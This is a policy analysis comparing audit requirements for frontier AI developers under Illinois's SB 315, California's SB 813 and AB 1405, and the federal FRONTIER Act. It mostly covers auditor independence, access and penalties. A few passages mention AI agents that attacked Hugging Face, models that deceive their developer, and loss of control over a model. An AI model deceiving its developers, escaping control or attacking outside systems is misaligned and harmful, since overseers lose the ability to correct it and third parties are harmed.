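Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the Trump administration strongly opposes any state law that regulates AI developers.

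The audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

The Act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition applies only if the model contributes by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. Audits under the Act therefore won't cover matters such as bias in hiring.

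From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its own written rules for assessing and reducing these risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company identifies dangerous abilities, decides whether to release a model and manages risks from using its models internally. The company must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on the same date or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

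### The auditor's independence and access

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Auditors do not need the state's approval, and a developer can keep the same one indefinitely.

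A developer can also replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, as factories could in Gujarat. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer clearly counts, but it is less clear whether free use of the developer's models, which METR accepted from OpenAI, does too.

Auditors must receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including full versions of anything the developer published with redactions. To protect its secrets, the developer may require auditors to read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are understandable, but an auditor who can't keep notes will struggle to compare this year's records with last year's. The Act does not specifically mention access to staff or the models. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but a developer could reply that they are not "materials".

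Employees could tell an auditor what is missing from the records. The Act protects safety staff who report a violation to the state, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not list the auditor.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, but the Act has no procedure for them to challenge a redaction.

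### What "substantially complied" means

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's requirements, which include following the developer's own framework. But the Act mostly lists the topics a framework must cover and lets the developer decide how strict to be.

Suppose one developer promises that three outside teams will test every new model for four weeks, but it falls behind schedule and uses only two teams for one model. A second developer promises to "consider relevant test results" before each release, and does so after running a few quick tests itself. The first developer's auditor may have to report a deviation, while the second developer passes despite testing far less thoroughly.

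A strategic provider would therefore write a vague framework. It could also relax the framework to match its current practice, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

The Act does not define "substantially" either. The report must describe "material" deviations, so auditors can leave out those they consider minor. But the penalty clause covers any failure by a developer to follow its framework, even a minor one, so a company could pass its audit and still have broken the law.

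Even so, the audit could establish whether a company keeps its published safety promises, which outsiders can't currently check. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. Because the frameworks are public, readers can compare them and see which companies promise little.

### The cost of skipping an audit

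Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. The maximum for each later violation is $3 million.

A developer could save money by skipping the audit. Large listed US companies pay an average of $13 million for a financial audit, according to the figure Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used. If an AI audit cost half as much, paying the fine would be cheaper. The attorney general might treat failure to publish a report as a further violation, but that would add only another $3 million. Publicity is probably the stronger deterrent, since everyone could see that the report was missing.

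### California starts with the auditors

California's existing law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a framework but not to have it audited, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills on 9 September 2026, Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit.

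The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets auditors apply for official recognition as "independent verification organizations". The state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria by 1 January 2028. It must consider an applicant's technical expertise, its methods for assessing risk and its independence from the companies it assesses. A recognised organisation may charge those companies market rates but not fees that depend on the result. The agency must develop procedures for withdrawing recognition, for example over conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.

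Working groups will advise the agency on these standards. They must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how the systems work, but their employers would benefit from standards that are easy to meet. Requiring competitors to take part may help a little, since each company has a reason to object to a rule that favours another.

Under SB 813, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, but it does not settle the case.

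The second law creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

Registered auditors may not have interests or relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. Under the final version, an auditor can begin negotiating for a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

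The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405 as "premature", according to Citizen Portal's account of a hearing. The Chamber argued that a register without objective auditing standards would lead to audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust". SB 813 partly addresses this objection by requiring the agency to publish criteria a year before the register's deadline. But Illinois developers must start hiring auditors in January 2028, just as those criteria are due, so firms that no state has vetted may conduct the first compulsory audits.

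Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that California was building the infrastructure for future audit requirements. Virginia may follow, since its legislature has asked a state commission to recommend how to license AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of audit

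Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. The House referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

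The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same computing threshold as Illinois but classifies companies by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

- A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It needs a yearly compliance audit.
- A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. It needs the yearly audit and continuing assessment by a licensed verifier.

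A new company that spent $2 billion on AI but earned only $100 million would therefore need an audit under the federal bill but not in Illinois. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If cheaper training methods made it possible to build a dangerous model below the threshold, only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

The yearly audit is nearly the same as the Illinois one, with similar rules on payment and financial interests. The main differences are that the auditor can also have access to staff and systems, and that the Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for the frameworks. If those requirements were specific, a company could no longer pass by promising very little.

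The licensed verifiers would have a harder task because they would judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate as well as whether the company follows them. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits of $10 billion a year but might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk if the yearly chance of the catastrophe is below 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1%. A verifier who estimates the chance at 0.5% would approve the safeguards, while one who estimates it at 2% would reject them, and there is no record of similar catastrophes to show which is right. If the benefits rose to $50 billion, the acceptable risk would rise to 5%, although the people who benefit may not be the ones who would be harmed.

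### How the verifiers would work

A company would choose its verifier from those the Under Secretary has licensed. The verifier must report at least every six months and send each report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company can't delay bad news. If new information invalidates an earlier favourable finding, the verifier must report this within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

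The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, including to check a verifier's findings or after a serious incident. The bill defines such incidents more broadly than Illinois does, and includes any loss of control over a model. In Illinois, a developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, although a separate clause covers some models that deceive their developer. An attack like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face would therefore probably count under the federal bill, while in Illinois it would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk.

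Fathom, which supports the bill, hopes for a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill provides for this in one respect, since a verifier would lose its licence if the models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the company had failed to act on its advice.

But victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that was merely careless would be immune. Without this protection, few firms might agree to assess risks that could bankrupt them. The protection also makes losing the licence the main penalty for carelessness, and that could come only after the harm was done.

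### What would happen to the state laws

The bill would prohibit states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the ban covers laws that states have already passed. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 315 among the laws the clause targets, which leaves little doubt that the sponsors intended to cover such laws. California's new laws might largely survive because they mainly regulate auditors rather than developers.

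OpenAI is among the bill's supporters. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues that a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Newsom has also called for national regulation, though he asked for "robust" rules.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Illinois could lose its audit requirement before the first audit takes place. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the federal compliance audits would have to start by March 2028, only two months after those in Illinois. The more demanding assessments would take longer to begin. The Under Secretary would have up to 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would have a year after the first suitable verifier received its licence to hire one. They might not do so until late 2028 or later, and Illinois could not require its own audits in the meantime.

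To avoid duplication, Illinois lets its agency designate a federal law whose rules, including those on audits, are equivalent or stricter. A developer that follows the designated law then also satisfies the Illinois law. The Illinois audit requirement would therefore remain in force until Congress passed one at least as strong.

### The three approaches compared

| | Illinois | California | FRONTIER, yearly audit | FRONTIER, licensed verifier |
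|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Every year from 2028 | No compulsory audit; criteria due by 2028, register by 2029 | Every year, starting within a year of enactment | At least every six months, plus extra assessments |
| Choice of auditor | Developer | Developer, from registered auditors from 2029 | Developer | Developer, from licensed verifiers |
| Payment | By developer, not tied to result | Market rates, not tied to result, for recognised organisations | By developer, not tied to result | Left to regulations on conflicts of interest |
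| Access | Necessary materials | No right of access in SB 813 | Materials, staff and systems | Materials, staff and systems |
| Publication | Redacted report within 30 days | Report goes to the audited company | Redacted report within 30 days | Redacted report within 30 days; government can see the full version |
| Consequences | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Auditor can lose its registration | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The same, plus possible emergency orders |

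Daily fines would remove the incentive to skip an audit, since a year without one could cost $365 million.

Several terms would still let a developer predict its audit. The Illinois Act lets the developer decide when in the year to hire the auditor and does not specify what period the audit must cover. The developer also writes the framework that the auditor judges it against. The yearly federal audit would be only slightly less predictable, because the government would set minimum standards for the framework.

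The extra assessments are the main exception. Suppose a developer switches off an expensive safeguard for three months each year, just after its audit. An auditor who checks only current practices will never notice. One extra assessment on a random date has a 25% chance of falling within those three months, and with two there is a 44% chance that at least one will. An auditor who searched the year's records thoroughly could also find the gap, but only if the developer had kept honest records.

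None of these laws requires or forbids auditors to compare the model they test with the one that users get, hide which questions count or arrive unannounced. The federal verifiers would have the best opportunity to do these things, because they can ask for access to systems and must propose their own testing methods when they apply for a licence. Because the bill does not require them to publish those methods, it would be easier to keep their tests unpredictable.

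### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach in January 2026, with four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. At the first level, outsiders examine a particular system for a limited time with limited access, much as in the best outside tests today. The fourth level is continuous verification designed to withstand deception, which could support an international treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

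An auditor at the first level can find problems in what the company provides, but probably won't notice if the company supplies a specially prepared model or leaves out an important document.

At the second and third levels, auditors see progressively more of the company and rely less on its own account. This makes deception harder because more records have to agree and more people have to stay silent. For example, if each employee who knew about a deception had a 95% chance of staying silent in an audit interview, there would be about a 60% chance that ten employees all stayed silent, but only a 21% chance that 30 did. METR's investigators had this advantage when they checked OpenAI's transcripts against the agents' message board. Such an audit could still fail if a few senior people controlled all the relevant records.

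Only the fourth level would aim to rule out deception by a determined company. The auditor would need continuous access and evidence that the company can't forge, such as proof of which model its computers are running. Nobody can provide this level today because cryptographic proofs are still too slow for the largest models.

SB 315 refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", which accountants developed for other purposes, and does not require any particular level of assurance. One auditor could comply with the law by reading policy documents for two weeks and another by interviewing dozens of engineers, and both could report that the developer had substantially complied. The report must describe the methods used, so careful readers could tell the difference, but stating an assurance level on the first page would make it obvious to other readers too.

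### Objections to compulsory private audits

There may not be enough qualified auditors. Latham & Watkins expect the rules on competence and independence to greatly limit who can qualify at first. Accounting firms may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety organisations may lack formal audit experience or the independence the law requires. The federal bill would let a verifier subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for it, so an accounting firm could work with AI researchers. It would also delay the verification requirement until a licensed firm has the capacity to accept the work. In Illinois, developers have until 2028 to prepare, and Levi and colleagues suggest they hold a trial audit before then.

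Cost is a weaker objection, because the laws cover only companies with large revenues or AI budgets. Even at $13 million, an audit would cost the smallest company covered in Illinois 2.6% of its revenue, and the largest companies a much smaller share. The time safety staff spend answering auditors may be worth more than the fee, particularly if several governments require similar audits. SB 813 is meant to limit this duplication by letting one audit satisfy different rules where possible.

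Dependence on clients is harder to avoid. Only a few companies train the largest models, so an auditor that specialises in them might have five clients and lose a fifth of its income if one left. A large accounting firm could more easily afford to lose a client, but might hope to sell that client other services. Rules against fees that depend on an audit's result don't help with either problem.

The Transparency Coalition argues that reputation keeps financial auditors honest, citing Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the energy company Enron's accounts. The collapse must have frightened other auditors, but Arthur Andersen also had a reputation to protect when it approved those accounts.

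Gujarat's reforms offer a more direct solution, in which someone other than the audited company chooses the auditor and pays it from a common fund. Illinois and the federal bill already charge large developers fees to cover administrative costs, and legislators could use a similar charge to pay auditors. The federal bill also has something close to Gujarat's re-checks, since the Under Secretary could order a second assessment to see whether the first was right. These would be at the Under Secretary's discretion, whereas Gujarat's re-checks were routine.

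Finally, an audit might make people feel safer than they should. A headline saying a company "passed its safety audit" could mean only that it substantially followed a vague framework. SB 813 requires the agency to state prominently that publishing its criteria does not mean the state endorses any AI system, but few people will read that statement. A better answer to this concern is that others can check published reports, as the state Comptroller did with New York's bias audits, though this depends on how much developers redact.

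### Public inspectors as an alternative

A government could send its own inspectors instead of requiring companies to hire auditors. These inspectors would not need the company to rehire them, and the law could let them demand evidence and arrive without warning. They could also compare several companies without persuading each one to admit them. Inspectors without legal powers are in a much weaker position. Anthropic, for example, could decline to submit a model to a British AI safety institute because the review was voluntary. The federal review of new frontier models that President Trump established by executive order in June 2026 is also voluntary, according to Latham & Watkins.

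Public inspectors don't always do better than private ones, as shown by the experiences of the Environmental Protection Agency with Volkswagen and New York City with hiring software. Government inspectors may be independent of the companies they inspect but still lack money, expertise or tests that the companies can't predict. AI companies can also pay experts much more than most governments can.

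Political influence is a further concern in the United States. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce, a member of the president's cabinet, would appoint the Under Secretary who licenses the verifiers and can order extra assessments. The Secretary alone would decide whether to suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A White House could discourage these officials from acting against a company it wanted to protect, or press them to find a risk at one it wanted to punish.

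The bill includes several safeguards against misuse of the emergency power. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final order after 90, although the Secretary can renew a final order with a new written finding. The company can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can challenge a final order in court. The Secretary must also report to Congress twice a year. These rules mainly protect companies from unjustified orders. They do less to protect the public if the Secretary fails to act on a well-founded warning, because the bill prohibits the rest of the federal government from restricting a model on the same grounds.

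Private verifiers would provide some protection against this. They could refer violations of the verification rules to state attorneys general who had opted in to the system, and those officials don't answer to the president. The states could then sue for penalties or a court order, but they couldn't use the emergency power to suspend a model. If the federal attorney general brought a case over the same violations, the states' case would have to wait.

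In a mixed system, public inspectors could re-check a random sample of private audits. Private auditors would do most of the audits, so the government would need fewer experts, and an auditor who protected a client would risk being exposed by an inspector the client did not pay. Drawing the sample by public lottery would also make it harder for officials to spare a favoured company.
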